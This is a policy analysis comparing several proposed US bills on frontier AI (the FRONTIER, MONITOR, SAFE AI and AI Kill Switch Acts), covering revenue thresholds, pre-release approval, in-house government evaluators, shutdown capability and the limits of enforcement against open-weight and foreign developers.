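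Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version shows how a law can reach developers regardless of who their customers are. It covered any developer that used more than 10^26 computing operations in total to train a model, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that it also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders suspending or restricting models, including those in internal use.

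But the July version would have left much of the gap open for a company with no product. To count as "large", a developer needed $50 million in revenue as well as $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would have fallen into the lowest tier and owed transparency reports only when it deployed a model. Only large developers would have had to report catastrophic risks from internal use (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026)). New York's revenue threshold also leaves out such a laboratory.

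Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would fill the gap in pre-release testing for developers that refuse all federal business, and would be especially useful for open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once published. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the requirement applies to release, so a developer might still be free to use an unapproved model in its own research.

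The SAFE AI Act would fill more of the gaps than either of the other two proposals. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal use and release. CAISI could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources used to develop them, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No purchasing clause gives the government comparable power, and a developer could not avoid the Act's requirements by giving up federal sales.

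A narrower bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). A developer could build that ability for models on its own servers, including models still in training, but would struggle to do so for open-weight models because other people control the copies.

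Any of these laws would still be difficult to enforce abroad. A Chinese laboratory that posts model weights online may have no American office to inspect and no American revenue from which to collect a fine. Congress could stop American cloud hosts from offering the laboratory's models, but that wouldn't control how the laboratory trained them.

The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timing. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency halting powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, developers would not face most of its requirements until mid-2028.
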